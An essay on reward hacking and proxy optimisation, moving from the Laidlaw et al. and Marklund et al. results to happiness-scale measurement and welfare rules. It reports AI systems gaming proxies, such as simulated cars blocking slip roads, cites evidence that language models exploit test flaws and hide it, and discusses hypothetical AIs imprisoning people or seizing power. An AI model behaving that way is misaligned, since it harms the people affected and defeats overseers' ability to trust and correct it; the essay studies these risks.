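A proxy usually looks sensible because it has tracked the goal in situations people have seen. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this. The definition starts from an ordinary way of behaving, called the base policy. A measure is a correlated proxy if its correlation with the true goal, r, is above zero across the situations and actions that arise under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a system optimised for the proxy does worse by the true goal than the base policy did. In a traffic simulation, average speed is a correlated proxy for short journeys, since faster traffic usually means people arrive sooner. Self-driving cars trained to raise average speed blocked the slip roads, so traffic already on the motorway moved freely and the cars waiting to join it never got on.

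Laidlaw and colleagues propose a penalty for departing from the base policy. It uses a quantity called the χ² divergence, which is the average, over everything the new system does, of how many times more common each situation and action has become, minus one. A system that picks from the best 10% of ordinary plans makes each plan it uses ten times as common, so its χ² is 9. With gains measured in standard deviations under the base policy, their theorem is:

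true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

The proxy is r times the true goal plus a part uncorrelated with it. A change in behaviour can raise the uncorrelated part by at most √((1 − r²)χ²), so any gain in the proxy beyond that amount must come from the true goal.

If the proxy has a correlation of 0.97 with the goal and its scores follow a bell curve, picking from the top 10% of plans by proxy score guarantees a true gain of at least 1.06 standard deviations. Picking from the top 1% guarantees only 0.25, and picking from the top 0.1% guarantees no gain. These are worst cases, so the actual gain may be larger, but a designer who wants the best guarantee should select less aggressively.

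The χ² penalty is much larger for rare extremes than the Kullback–Leibler penalty. When errors follow a power law, the model that produces a hugely overrated text once in a million replies has a tiny Kullback–Leibler divergence but a χ² divergence of about 10¹⁵. Even the square root of that is over 30 million, so the penalty would almost certainly outweigh the gain of 1,000 points.

Small changes in a system's actions can add up to a large change in outcomes. In a simulation of diabetes care, a system gave only slightly less insulin than normal at each step, but the patient's blood sugar drifted far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise unfamiliar situations as well as unfamiliar actions. In the traffic and diabetes simulations, the system trained with their preferred penalty achieved about 85% of the improvement over the base policy that training on the true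 goal would have brought. In a simulation of pandemic policy, it achieved only 11%. These figures are for the best of several penalty strengths, judged by the true goal, which a designer couldn't observe outside a simulation. The theorem doesn't guarantee that an improvement exists, and applying it requires an estimate of r, so someone must be able to judge at least a sample of ordinary outcomes.

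Marklund and colleagues are pessimistic about any fixed proxy that a very capable system maximises, but they also prove a result, Goldilocks' Law, that supports limiting how far the proxy is pursued. Their system weighs the proxy score against a penalty for moving away from safe, uninformed behaviour, and a number λ sets how much the score counts. However few bits of information about human values the designer can supply, there is some proxy that uses no more than that many bits, and some λ, for which the system does better than the uninformed behaviour. The result mainly requires that some of the uninformed options are sometimes better than others.

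For example, suppose a system chooses among a thousand policies. Six hundred have a proxy score of 0 and a true value of 5, another 399 have a score of 1 and a value of 7, and one has a score of 3 and a value of 0. The system picks each policy with a probability proportional to e^(λ × score). The average true value is 5.79 at λ = 0, rises to 6.21 at λ = 1, then falls to 5.98 at λ = 2 and 0.13 at λ = 5.

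Goldilocks' Law shows that a good setting exists but not how to find it, and the improvement may be tiny. Marklund and colleagues also point out that limiting a system's capabilities limits what people can get from it. Much of the appeal of very capable AI is that it might find a cure for cancer that no doctor would have thought of. A method that keeps the system close to familiar behaviour is least useful for such discoveries.

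### Who can tell that things are getting worse

Neth considers two remedies that don't require a safe limit in advance. One is to keep changing the proxy. In the version proposed by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, whose theorem on omitted features he examines, the designers find at each stage the feature where a little more of the budget would do the most good and the one where it would do the least, and have the system trade only between those two. In the city with happiness of 4 and beauty of 2, for example, a small amount of the budget adds four times as much beauty as happiness, so the next proxy should include both and let the system move back towards beauty. Under their conditions, the process ends at the best attainable state. But it requires measuring every feature and how much each matters, and Neth notes that people who could do that would hardly need a proxy.

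The other remedy, which Neth calls "chill optimization", requires less. The system pursues the best available proxy until things start to get worse, and then people switch it off, look for a better proxy and start again. In the city that starts with happiness and beauty of 3 each, people would stop the system soon after the spare budget ran out, when true utility began to drop. The process may never reach the best state, but it avoids most of the damage. He thinks it is a plausible remedy in public policy, and also in AI if the systems let people switch them off.

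His objection is that somebody has to know whether true utility is rising or falling. This is hard to tell if utility depends on things nobody can measure, and the harm may arrive years after its cause. Even when life is plainly getting worse, the cause may be a recession or a flood, and the proxy may still be doing some good. *Embedded Agency* points out that adversaries have no incentive to start manipulating a measure until testing is over, so gaming is likely to come with little warning.

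Each kind of limit has the same difficulty, because it depends on information about how the proxy relates to the goal, which can't come from the proxy itself. A quantiliser needs a trusted distribution, early stopping needs the angle between the proxy and the goal, and the method of Laidlaw and colleagues needs a correlation between the two. But this is much less information than a full definition of happiness. People may be able to recognise that a city is in trouble, or that its planners' proposals are mostly harmless, without being able to say exactly what makes a life go well.

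### What an uncertain system would do

A system might account for the imperfection of its measure instead of depending on people to supply that information. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, examines the simplest version in *All I know is Goodhart*. Let V be the proxy, U the true goal and W = U − V the difference between them. Suppose the system is given V but is uncertain about W, and assigns each possible W the same probability as −W. The expected value of W is then zero, so the expected value of U is V. A system that maximises the expected value of U will therefore maximise V, just as it would if it were certain that V was the true goal.

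For example, suppose a city's current plan scores 5 and is really worth 5. The highest-scoring plan scores 9, but that score is off by 6 and is equally likely to be too low or too high, so the plan is really worth either 15 or 3. Its expected value is 9, so the system chooses it.

Armstrong replies that people know more than this. In his example, a factory counts straight pieces of metal when its real goal is to make nails. The opposite error would mean that the real goal was twice the number of pieces of metal minus the number of nails, which nobody would want. When people cite Goodhart's law, they usually mean that the plan that scores highest on the proxy is worse than carrying on as before. If the city's system is given that information, it can rule out the value of 15, so the plan must be worth 3 and the system rejects it.

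This small piece of knowledge does change the system's behaviour, though the benefit may be limited. A commenter objects that the system can move on to a very different plan that scores almost as high, such as one that scores 8.9 in the city example. If the two plans' errors are unrelated, knowing that the first is bad gives no reason to doubt the second. Another commenter shows that even with detailed knowledge, the system may not know when to stop. Suppose it knows that the proxy omits exactly one good thing, which draws on the same limited resources as the good the proxy counts. The system shouldn't start pursuing the proxy if the omitted good is worth more and no resources are spare, but it should never stop if the omitted good is worth less.

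Armstrong agrees that the one restriction isn't enough to find the true goal, and wants to add more of what people know about their values. Marklund and colleagues similarly suggest that a system that kept learning, instead of maximising a goal fixed in advance, could get feedback on what it does, ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and find other clues in the world around it about what people want. They leave open when this would prevent a catastrophe.

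### Whether understanding happiness is enough

Language models already contain a great deal of such knowledge. If you ask one how to cheer up a lonely neighbour, it will suggest a visit or a shared meal. If you propose secretly drugging him, it will explain why he would object. In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 could judge outcomes in everyday situations about as well as most people, and that this counted against earlier warnings about how hard human values are to specify. On this view, nobody needs a formula for happiness, because the system can use the word as people do. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, similarly uses ethical words such as "good" in their ordinary sense, without giving them a special definition.

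This is a strong reply to the worry that a machine would confuse happiness with smiling faces. It also avoids the mistake, made in some versions of that worry, of assuming that a machine treats an instruction as a formula to maximise whatever the consequences. A person who promises to make their grandmother happy understands how much is being asked of them, and doesn't try to create as many happy grandmothers as possible. A language model can understand the scope of a request too.

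Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI replied that they had always expected an advanced AI to understand human values, but doubted that its makers could get it to act on them. Hibbard's design has the same gap between understanding and acting. Neth cites recent evidence that language models exploit flaws in the tests they are trained on and hide that they do so, and it is hard to believe that those models don't know what the programmers wanted. Using a model's understanding as a score for another system to maximise is also risky, because the model's verdicts become a proxy, and a wide enough search may find cases that the model misjudges.

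In a 2023 essay, Nate Soares of MIRI separates two ways an AI trained to make people happy could go wrong. Suppose two systems both tell jokes, bring flowers and listen to people's troubles during training. When the first becomes powerful, it locks everyone in a cell and keeps them on opiates, because it was pursuing happiness with the wrong concept of it. The second turns to projects that have little to do with happiness, because its kindness came from a mixture of other goals that happened to produce kind behaviour in training.

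A better understanding of happiness might stop a system from giving people opiates, but it wouldn't fix the system that never pursued happiness, because that one could already understand the word perfectly. Both systems behave the same way during training, so their makers can't tell them apart, or see that either is unsafe, by watching them at that stage. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training will generally produce goals that differ from the intended ones. They point out that evolution gave people a taste for sugar because it provides energy, and people now make sweeteners that provide none.

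The analogy shows that such a gap can arise but not how large it will be in AI systems. Developers can examine a model, change its training and try again, whereas evolution worked without foresight. It is also unclear whether current models pursue any goal the way a maximiser does. Marklund and colleagues note that a model whose training has ended isn't explicitly optimising an objective, though it may behave as if it were, and they call for research on when such systems are safe.

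### How much a small error costs

If a system ended up with goals close to the intended ones, we would still need to know how much the difference matters. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky claims that leaving out even one part of human values could destroy nearly all the value of the future. His example is a mind that shares every human value except the dislike of boredom. It might find the single best experience and repeat it for ever.

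The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks in *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024) whether small errors in a goal would really be disastrous. People's values differ too. If every small difference were disastrous under strong optimisation, a future shaped by a thoughtful stranger's values might be almost as empty, by your standards, as one shaped by a machine's. Someone who finds that hard to believe has a reason to doubt that value is so fragile. But the comparison could instead be a reason to worry about strong optimisation by people as well. No one has ever had the power to optimise the world completely, so human history provides little evidence of what would happen if someone did.

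Maximising an imperfect proxy does little harm if the proxy's error is small for every outcome the system could bring about. Suppose the proxy is always within ε of the true utility. It can then overrate the chosen outcome by at most ε and underrate the best one by at most ε, so the chosen outcome is at most 2ε worse than the best, however hard the system searches. But Laidlaw and colleagues find that in many realistic cases of reward hacking, the proxy and the true goal differ by arbitrarily large amounts in some situations, even though they agree well in ordinary ones.

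The loss from pursuing an imperfect goal also depends on how the parts of a good life combine. In Neth's example, where true utility is happiness plus beauty, a system that maximises happiness alone loses all the beauty but keeps 64% of the best possible total. If true utility were happiness multiplied by beauty, the same outcome would be worth nothing. Yudkowsky's example of boredom is persuasive because variety seems to multiply the value of other experiences, so they are worth very little without it. Freedom may work the same way, but it is less plausible that every part of human values does.

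In the 2025 essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith questions whether an AI must fully share human values to be safe. A system whose goals would be terrible if it maximised them without limit may still follow instructions reliably in the situations it actually meets. Its makers then need it to refuse every chance to take over. This is a narrower requirement than fully sharing human values, but it is still demanding, because nobody can safely test a system by giving it a real chance to take over.

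## Whether survey scores of happiness can be averaged

A cautious system that considers only ordinary plans still has to rank them. If its proxy is the average life satisfaction score, the ranking depends on how much each step on the scale is worth.

In the example with four people, plan Q (9, 9, 9, 1) has a mean of 7 and plan P (6, 6, 6, 6) has a mean of 6. Replacing every score with its natural logarithm keeps the scores in the same order but changes the gaps between them. The step from 1 to 2 becomes 0.69, while the step from 8 to 9 becomes 0.12. P's mean is now 1.79 and Q's is (2.20 + 2.20 + 2.20 + 0)/4 = 1.65, so P now has the higher mean. If the scores are only ordinal, neither set of numbers is more correct.

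Many other transformations have the same effect. Moving from P to Q raises three people's scores from 6 to 9 and lowers one person's from 6 to 1, so P has the higher average whenever the distance from 1 to 6 is more than three times the distance from 6 to 9. It is 1.7 times as long if the scores are equally spaced, and 4.4 times as long if we take their logarithms.

Someone might use logarithms because they believe that steps near the bottom of the scale are larger changes in satisfaction, or because they believe that all the steps are equal but want to give more weight to people who are badly off. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, but evidence could support or refute only the beliefs about the size of the steps.

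### How Bond and Lang reverse a ranking

Robbins doubted that anyone could compare two people's satisfaction. In *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, Bond and Lang (2014) raise a problem that would remain even if everyone used the scale the same way. One of their examples is Moving to Opportunity, an American experiment that offered randomly chosen families in public housing a rent voucher they could use only in areas with a poverty rate below 10%. In a long-term follow-up, 26.2% of those who had moved with the voucher called themselves very happy, 56.4% pretty happy and 17.4% not too happy. The comparison group's figures were 24.2%, 47.0% and 28.8%.

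Moving seems to have made people happier on average. Bond and Lang's argument against drawing this conclusion runs as follows:

1. Happiness varies continuously, and each answer covers an interval of it. People say "pretty happy" if their happiness lies between two thresholds. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, so set the thresholds at 0 and 1.
2. Suppose happiness follows a bell curve in each group. The shares of the three answers then determine each curve's mean and standard deviation. These are 0.60 and 0.63 for the movers, and 0.44 and 0.79 for the comparison group.
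3. Because the comparison group is more spread out, it has more people at the very top despite its lower mean. For any level of happiness above 1.20, a larger share of the comparison group than of the movers exceeds it.
4. Now stretch the top of the scale by replacing each value x with e^(cx), where c is a positive number. Everyone keeps their place in the order and gives the same answer as before. The average becomes e^(cμ + c²σ²/2), where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation of the original curve. As c grows, the spread matters more. The two groups tie when c is about 1.33, and above that the comparison group is happier.

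Bond and Lang suggest this could be true if most families gained from moving, while a few who had been extremely happy in their old neighbourhood lost something they couldn't replace.

The method works for almost any two groups, because standard deviations estimated from large samples are practically never equal. If the group with the higher mean also has the larger standard deviation, stretching the bottom of the scale reverses the ranking instead. Dropping the assumption of a bell curve doesn't help. With three possible answers, ranking the averages would then require, among other things, that nobody in one group chose the lowest answer and nobody in the other chose the highest.

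In an empirical appendix, Bond and Lang (2018) applied the method to nine well-known findings and reversed all of them. To show how extreme each transformation was, they compared the skew of the resulting happiness distribution with the skew of American incomes and wealth. The mean is at the 74th percentile for income and the 80th for wealth, because a few very large values pull it up. The table covers the findings that compare two groups or follow a trend.

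| Finding | Part of the scale to stretch | Skew needed for a reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Americans became no happier as the country grew richer | Bottom | Much less than income |
| Married men are happier than single men | Top | Less than income |
| Moving to Opportunity made people happier | Top | Slightly less than income |
| Married people without children at home are happier than those with them | Bottom | About the same as wealth |
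| Disabled people are less happy | Top | Far more than wealth |
| American women's happiness fell relative to men's | Bottom | Far more than wealth |
| Married women are happier than single women | Bottom | Far more than wealth |

The other reversals concern whole rankings or the relative size of effects. Nigeria came first of 59 countries when Bond and Lang stretched the top of the scale to match the skew of wealth, and last when they stretched the bottom as much. Iraq stayed in the bottom ten throughout. In Denmark, happiness rose steadily with age under one transformation and fell steadily under the other. When happiness was assumed to follow a bell curve, a rise in unemployment lowered national happiness 1.73 times as much as an equal rise in inflation, but when the top was stretched slightly, the two lowered it equally.

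Bond and Lang (2019) call their transformations plausible. This is easier to accept for the finding about married men than for the one about married women, which would require almost everyone in the group to be happier than the group's mean. Bond and Lang themselves expect disabled people to be less happy on a broad range of scales. However, they tried only one family of transformations, so a milder transformation of another shape might reverse the findings that were harder to reverse. The comparison with income is also only a rough guide, since happiness needn't be distributed like income.

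When a survey offered at least four answers, Bond and Lang also tested whether different groups used the same thresholds. They rejected that hypothesis every time. But in surveys with many thousands of respondents, such a test detects even small differences, so the results don't show that the differences are large.

### Which distortions are plausible

Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, ask when changing the numbers assigned to survey answers can reverse a finding. They compare the share of each group that answers at or below each point on the scale. If one group has the smaller share at every point below the top, it has the higher mean under any numbering that keeps the answers in order.

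The families in Moving to Opportunity pass this test. Among the movers, 17.4% answered "not too happy", compared with 28.8% of the comparison group, and 73.8% answered either "not too happy" or "pretty happy", compared with 75.8%. Bond and Lang's reversal therefore relies entirely on differences in happiness between people who gave the same answer. Kaiser and Vendrik call such reversals highly speculative because the survey contains no information about those differences.

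Relabelling can reverse a finding only when a change moves people up in one part of the scale and down in another. In the United States between 1973 and 2006, income per head rose and the share of people who said they were "not too happy" fell, but the share who said they were "very happy" fell about twice as much. With the labels 1, 2 and 3, average happiness fell slightly. It would have risen if the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" were more than 2.11 times as large as the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy". Kaiser and Vendrik accept that such a ratio may be plausible. But even if the upper step were zero, the rise would not be statistically significant, so they conclude that no relabelling gives good evidence that growth made Americans happier.

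They also examined German survey data and found reversals impossible or implausible for almost all the standard demographic variables. They think that people treat the steps on long scales as roughly equal, and that three-point scales are less reliable.

Plant (2020), in *A Happy Possibility About Happiness (And Other Subjective) Scales*, explains why respondents might use a happiness scale in the same way. He treats a survey as a conversation in which respondents want researchers to understand them. They can't confer on what the numbers mean, so each has to guess how the others will use them. The economist Thomas Schelling posed a similar problem when he asked students where and when they would meet a stranger in New York if the two couldn't communicate. The most common answer was noon at Grand Central Station. Plant thinks the equivalent for a happiness scale is to let 0 and 10 stand for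 the lowest and highest levels that occur in real life, with equal steps between them.

If everyone does this, scores are cardinal and comparable. Plant acknowledges that the argument shows what it would be sensible for people to do, not what they actually do. He also notes that people skip happiness questions about as rarely as questions about whether they are married, which would be odd if the numbers seemed arbitrary to them. This is weak evidence because, in another of his examples, people will also readily rate the clouds out of ten.

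In his later paper, Plant compares people's scales to measuring sticks that may be bent or of different lengths. Random differences between people's scales cancel out in a large sample, but a distortion they all share doesn't. If the steps on everyone's scale grew larger towards the top, surveying more people wouldn't help. Plant reviewed the evidence and concluded that plausible distortions would change few practical conclusions. At worst, he expected the ranking of countries to change slightly and women to turn out happier than men, the opposite of what current research suggests.

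How comparable scores need to be depends on what a decision compares. Suppose Ann's and Ben's scales cover equally wide ranges of satisfaction, but Ann's starts from a higher level. A one-point gain is then the same increase in satisfaction for both, but a score of 7 means more satisfaction for Ann than for Ben. With scales that differ only in this way, we can add up the gains and losses from moving from P to Q, because the same four people live under either plan. But we can't tell which of the four is worst off, or whether one country is happier than another.

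### Measuring the steps

Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, tried to observe the steps between scores directly. In April 2026 they surveyed 1,127 adults in Britain and the United States. Respondents rated their life satisfaction from 0 to 10, then saw a line with a slider for each number. The sliders for 1 to 9 started in random positions, and respondents had to place them so that the distances between numbers showed how they had understood the scale.

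Kaiser and Lepinteur summarise how uneven the steps between neighbouring numbers on the scale are with a number C, the standard deviation of the step sizes divided by its largest possible value. C is 0 if all the steps are equal and 1 if one step covers the whole scale. The average in their preferred analysis was 0.17. About 36% of respondents said they had meant the steps to be exactly equal, roughly another third had a C below 0.2, and very few were above 0.5.

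They call this mildly non-linear, which seems fair, though sliders left in their random starting positions would have given an average C of only about 0.3. Some of the unevenness may come from the task's difficulty. Other methods mostly gave lower figures. When a random half of another sample was told to treat the steps as equal, the difference between the halves implied a C of 0.12. When people rated their own height from 0 to 10 and then reported it in ordinary units, C was 0.14. For weight it was 0.17 in one survey and 0.24 in another. Kaiser and Lepinteur consider 0.15 to 0.20 the plausible range for life satisfaction.

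They then re-examined over 40,000 estimates from more than 80 economics papers and calculated how uneven the scale would have to be to overturn each one. The table gives results for the 73 papers on wellbeing. The figures for significance cover only the estimates that the papers' conclusions relied on.

| Change in the result | Share possible with any relabelling | Share possible with plausible relabelling |
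|---|---|---|
| An effect changes sign | About 60% | About 25% |
| A significant effect becomes insignificant | 24% | 15% |
| An insignificant effect becomes significant | 60% | 30% |

The 25% is less of a concern because most of the estimates were for control variables that the papers never printed. Among the main results that were statistically significant at the 5% level, practically none changed sign under a plausible relabelling. However, about 85% of results with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 could lose significance.

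Kaiser and Lepinteur also addressed the differences in happiness among people who give the same answer, on which Bond and Lang's reversal of the Moving to Opportunity result relies. They asked people to rate their lives both in whole numbers and on a continuous scale, and the two versions gave nearly identical results. In the leading economics journals, relabelling could reverse 41% of the estimates for wellbeing, 56% for attitudes to risk and 58% for trust, so an economist who accepts averages of trust scores has little reason to reject averages of happiness scores.

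The sizes of effects were much less stable than their signs. In data on 1.2 million Americans, if the steps between scores are equal, someone on the median income of $54,000 would need about $226,000 more a year to make up for being unemployed. With C at 0.20, the figure could be from $186,000 to $312,000. Averaged across nine studies, the harm of unemployment was two to five times the benefit of multiplying household income by about 2.7, depending on which plausible scale was used.

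### What people think about when they choose a number

With sliders, people explain their scale after they have used it. For *Evidence Against the Simple Validity of Life Satisfaction Scales*, Fabian, Kaiser and colleagues (2024) had about a hundred people in Britain think aloud as they answered, and questioned them for 30 to 60 minutes. The interviews in this early draft broadly support the view that the scale measures satisfaction with life. But the respondents rarely described their use of the scale as linear, and many didn't use the top of it. Older people were more likely to rate how their life had gone than how it was going.

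Before giving a number, a person has to decide which parts of life to consider, how much each part matters, and how good a life has to be to earn an 8. Fabian and colleagues compare the last decision to marking essays. Two teachers may agree that an essay is among the best in the class, yet one gives it 70 and the other 88. They also cite a study in which British respondents treated 10 as the ideal, while the average "desired condition" for Japanese respondents was 8.3. If people throughout a country avoid the top of the scale, surveying more of them won't correct for it.

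The interview and slider results seem to conflict, since more than a third of the slider respondents said they had wanted equal steps. One explanation is that people have no definite spacing in mind until they are asked for one, and then choose the most natural one. If so, the sliders may make scales look more linear than they were when people gave their scores. The interviews may make scales look less linear than they were, because someone who can't describe their scale as linear may still use it that way.

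Fabian and colleagues also found that major shocks seemed to change what the numbers meant to people. In *Scale Norming Undermines the Use of Life Satisfaction Scale Data*, Fabian (2021) uses the term "scale norming" for such a change between surveys. A woman who rates her life 8 may fall in love, get a better job and still answer 8 the next year, because she can now imagine a better life and wants to leave room for it. Her score doesn't show the improvement because her scale has stretched.

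After a misfortune, people may lower their standards for what counts as a satisfying life. Studies have found that the reported satisfaction of people with serious injuries returns much of the way to its former level within a few years. Psychologists usually explain this as adaptation, a real recovery in how people judge their lives. But people with spinal cord injuries also have higher rates of depression and suicide. Bond and Lang's estimates from British data suggest that disabled people require less satisfaction before choosing the highest answers, so part of the apparent recovery may come from lower standards. These estimates are tentative because they assume that satisfaction follows a bell curve.

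Suppose the city adopts plan Q, and after three years the fourth person's score rises from 1 to 4 although their circumstances haven't changed. The mean rises from 7 to 7.75. This is a real gain if the person has come to terms with their situation, but not if they have only lowered their standards for a 4. The scores are the same in both cases, so a system that maximises them would rate lowering people's standards as highly as improving their lives.

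### What a maximiser needs from the scale

To find out whether unemployment makes people unhappy, a researcher needs only the sign of the effect, and there is good evidence for that. A system that maximises happiness has to choose between options that all do some good, so it needs the relative sizes of their effects.

Suppose a city can either save 100 jobs or double the incomes of 400 households, and one unit of benefit is the gain from multiplying one household's income by 2.7. Doubling an income is worth about 0.69 units, so the 400 households gain about 277. If preventing one person's unemployment is worth two units, saving the jobs brings 200 and the city should raise incomes. If it is worth five, saving the jobs brings 500 and is clearly better. Both two and five units lie within the plausible range from the nine studies.

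The choice between P and Q is just as sensitive to uneven steps. By Kaiser and Lepinteur's measure, the least uneven scale on which the two plans tie has a C of 0.08. On that scale, each step from 1 to 6 is worth 1.18 ordinary points, and each step from 6 to 9 is worth 0.66. Each of their methods found more distortion than this on average. It doesn't follow that P is better, because C doesn't indicate which steps are larger. Fabian and colleagues cite tests in which the scale was less sensitive to differences near the top. If steps there cover more satisfaction than steps lower down, Q's lead would grow.

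Optimisation makes such errors worse because it favours whatever the scale overrates. Suppose a system has £90,000 and can raise people from 8 to 9 for £900 each or from 3 to 4 for £1,000 each. It can add 100 points near the top or 90 near the bottom, so it chooses the larger total and spends everything on people who are already satisfied. If a step near the top is worth half as much as one near the bottom, those 100 points are worth only 50 near the bottom, where the system could have added 90.

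A city could act only on comparisons that hold for every plausible spacing of the steps, but then it couldn't rank P and Q. Better evidence could narrow the range of plausible spacings. Kaiser and Lepinteur couldn't establish the exact shape of people's scales, and their main survey covered only one kind of wellbeing question. Plant points out that if several methods agreed on where the larger steps are, researchers could correct for them. Surveys can compare how people use the scale by asking everyone to rate the same imaginary life, since differences in those ratings suggest who is generous and who is strict. They can also ask people to rate their past lives again by their present standards, to detect scales that shift. But this relies on memory, and Kahneman's cold-water experiment suggests that people remember even a minute of discomfort inaccurately.

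Researchers could also tie the scale to behaviour. Kaiser and Lepinteur cite earlier work in which lower satisfaction with a job, a home or health predicted that people would act to leave or change it, and the relationship was close to a straight line. This supports treating the steps between points on the scale as equal, provided that the chance of leaving rises evenly with dissatisfaction. Bond and Lang object that the spacing may depend on which outcome researchers choose. They also ask why anyone would then prefer the happiness score to the outcome itself. They consider the evidence strong that Moving to Opportunity reduced symptoms of depression, whatever it did to average happiness. Still, a measure of depression can't show how much better a very happy life is than a fairly contented one, which a city that wants to maximise happiness would also need to know.

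## How to weigh average happiness against its spread

Suppose better evidence showed that the steps on the life satisfaction scale are equal and that everyone uses it alike. The average for plan Q (9, 9, 9, 1), which is 7, would then really be higher than the average of 6 for plan P (6, 6, 6, 6). Many people would still hesitate to choose Q because the fourth person scores only 1. Before a maximising system can take that hesitation into account, someone has to decide how much average happiness to give up for a smaller spread.

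The scores 9, 9, 9 and 1 could belong to four people, as in plan Q. They could also be Ann's scores in four successive decades, or four equally likely results of an operation she is considering. The mean is 7 and the variance is 12 in every case, but the reasons to object to the spread differ. Ann lives through all four decades, so the good ones may make up for the bad one. She will get only one result from the operation, and she can decide for herself whether to take the risk. In plan Q, the fourth person gets nothing from the others' 9s and may never have agreed to the plan.

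A policy can reduce one kind of spread without changing another. If four people take turns scoring 1 for a year and score 9 in the other three years, the variance is 12 every year, but each person averages 7 over the four years. If they instead draw lots once to decide who scores 1 in all four years, they have equal prospects before the draw, but one person ends up averaging 1 and the others 9.

### Subtracting the variance

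In 1952 the economist Harry Markowitz proposed that investors weigh the expected return of a portfolio against its variance. The same idea gives a simple rule for happiness:

score = mean − λ × variance

The number λ sets how much the spread counts. Plan P has no variance, so it scores 6 whatever λ is. Plan Q scores 7 − 12λ, so P scores higher when λ exceeds 1/12, or about 0.083.

The rule can give a lower score to a change that makes one person much happier and harms nobody. Compare P with a plan under which three people still score 6 but the fourth scores 10. The mean is 7, and the squared distances from it are 1, 1, 1 and 9, so the variance is 3. With λ = 0.5, the new plan scores 7 − 1.5 = 5.5, which is less than P's 6.

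A smaller λ doesn't solve the problem. Suppose three people score 1 and the fourth rises from 9 to 10. The mean goes up by 0.25 and the variance by about 3.19, so the rule treats this change as a loss whenever λ is above 0.078. Any λ large enough for the rule to rank P above Q is also large enough for it to treat this harmless gain as a loss.

The variance causes this fault because it squares the distances from the average, so a very high score counts heavily against a plan. Another rule subtracts from the average score half the average gap between two people picked at random, where the same person may be picked twice. In plan Q, the chance that exactly one of the two is the fourth person is 3/8, and the gap is then 8. The average gap is therefore 3, and the plan scores 7 − 1.5 = 5.5. P still scores higher than Q, but 6, 6, 6, 10 now scores 6.25 and beats P. For four people, this rule is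 equivalent to a weighted average with weights of 7/16 for the lowest score, then 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16. All the weights are positive, so no one's gain can lower the result.

### Giving priority to the worse off

The minimum rule ranks plans by their lowest score, so P, whose lowest score is 6, ranks above Q, whose lowest is 1. A plan that put all four people at 2 would also rank above Q, because the rule does not count gains to anyone except the worst off. People associate the rule with the philosopher John Rawls, although he applied his version to things like income and opportunity rather than happiness.

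The British economist Anthony Atkinson worked with a family of rules that lie between adding up everyone's score and counting only the lowest. Each person's score U contributes U^(1−α)/(1−α) to the total, or the logarithm of U when α is 1, so a small gain to someone at U counts in proportion to U^(−α). With α = 0.5, a small gain to someone at 1 counts three times as much as the same gain to someone at 9. Setting α = 0 gives Bentham's simple addition, and the rule approaches the minimum as α grows without limit (Layard and Oparina, 2026, *What is the public's social welfare function?*).

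To compare plans, one can find each plan's equal score, which is the score that would be as good under the rule as the actual scores if everyone had it. Atkinson's index of inequality is the fraction by which the equal score falls below the mean. The equal score for plan P is always 6, and the table gives the figures for plan Q.

| α | Equal score as good as Q | Atkinson's index for Q | Better plan |
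|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the mean) | 7 | 0 | Q |
| 0.5 | 6.25 | 0.11 | Q |
| 1 (the geometric mean) | 5.20 | 0.26 | P |
| 2 | 3 | 0.57 | P |
| No limit (the minimum) | 1 | 0.86 | P |

The two plans tie when α is about 0.63. For any finite α, the rule also ranks 6, 6, 6, 10 above P, because every gain raises a plan's score.

These rules need a scale with a meaningful zero, because adding the same number to every score can change the ranking. The geometric mean, which multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root, gives 6 for P and 5.2 for Q. If we add 10 to every score, it gives 16 for P and 16.6 for Q, so the ranking reverses even though the four people are just as happy as before. A survey could easily number the same eleven answers from 1 to 11 instead of 0 to 10, which would move the α at which P and Q tie from 0.63 to about 0.80. When α is 1 or more, a single person at 0 also outweighs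 everyone else. In the geometric mean, for example, one score of 0 makes the whole product 0. About 3% of the people Layard and Oparina surveyed answered 0, so the geometric mean for their whole sample would be 0.

The economist Serge-Christophe Kolm studied a rule that avoids both problems. Each point a person gains counts for a fixed percentage less than the point below it, wherever the scale starts. If that percentage is at least 14%, the rule ranks P above Q. It still requires the steps on the scale to be equal, and someone still has to choose the percentage.

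### Whether spread matters in itself

People who add up happiness accept that inequality does harm. It may cause envy, crime or distrust, which make people less happy, so the sum already counts them. The philosophical dispute is about whether spread matters apart from such effects.

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi's argument for summing happiness. Suppose an official has one dose of a medicine that would bring 10 units of happiness to either Ann or Ben. The total is 10 whoever gets it, so tossing a coin to decide also has an expected total of 10. Anyone who maximises the expected sum must therefore be indifferent between the toss and giving the dose to Ann. Diamond thought the toss was better, because it gives Ben a fair chance.

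A defender of summing can reply that lotteries are useful because they stop officials from favouring their friends and spare people resentment, which again affects happiness. Diamond's view also seems to allow no end to the tossing. If the coin lands in Ann's favour, the official has the same options as before, and Ben might ask for another toss. One can reasonably answer that Ben has already had his chance, but this makes the right choice depend on what happened earlier, as Broome's advice to Cara did.

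A fair lottery doesn't satisfy someone who objects to unequal results. Suppose one coin toss gives Ann and Ben 10 each on heads and 0 each on tails, while a second toss decides which of them gets 10 and which gets 0. Each person has the same prospects in both, so by Harsanyi's premises the two tosses are equally good. Someone who dislikes unequal results will prefer the first toss because it treats Ann and Ben alike, even though it may leave both with nothing.

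The best-known argument against valuing equality for its own sake is the levelling-down objection, which Derek Parfit named in a 1991 lecture. If inequality is bad in itself, then lowering the three 9s in plan Q to 1 makes things better in one respect, although it benefits nobody. Parfit thought many people would find this absurd. The variance rule has a worse implication, because when λ is above 0.5 it ranks everyone at 1 above plan Q overall.

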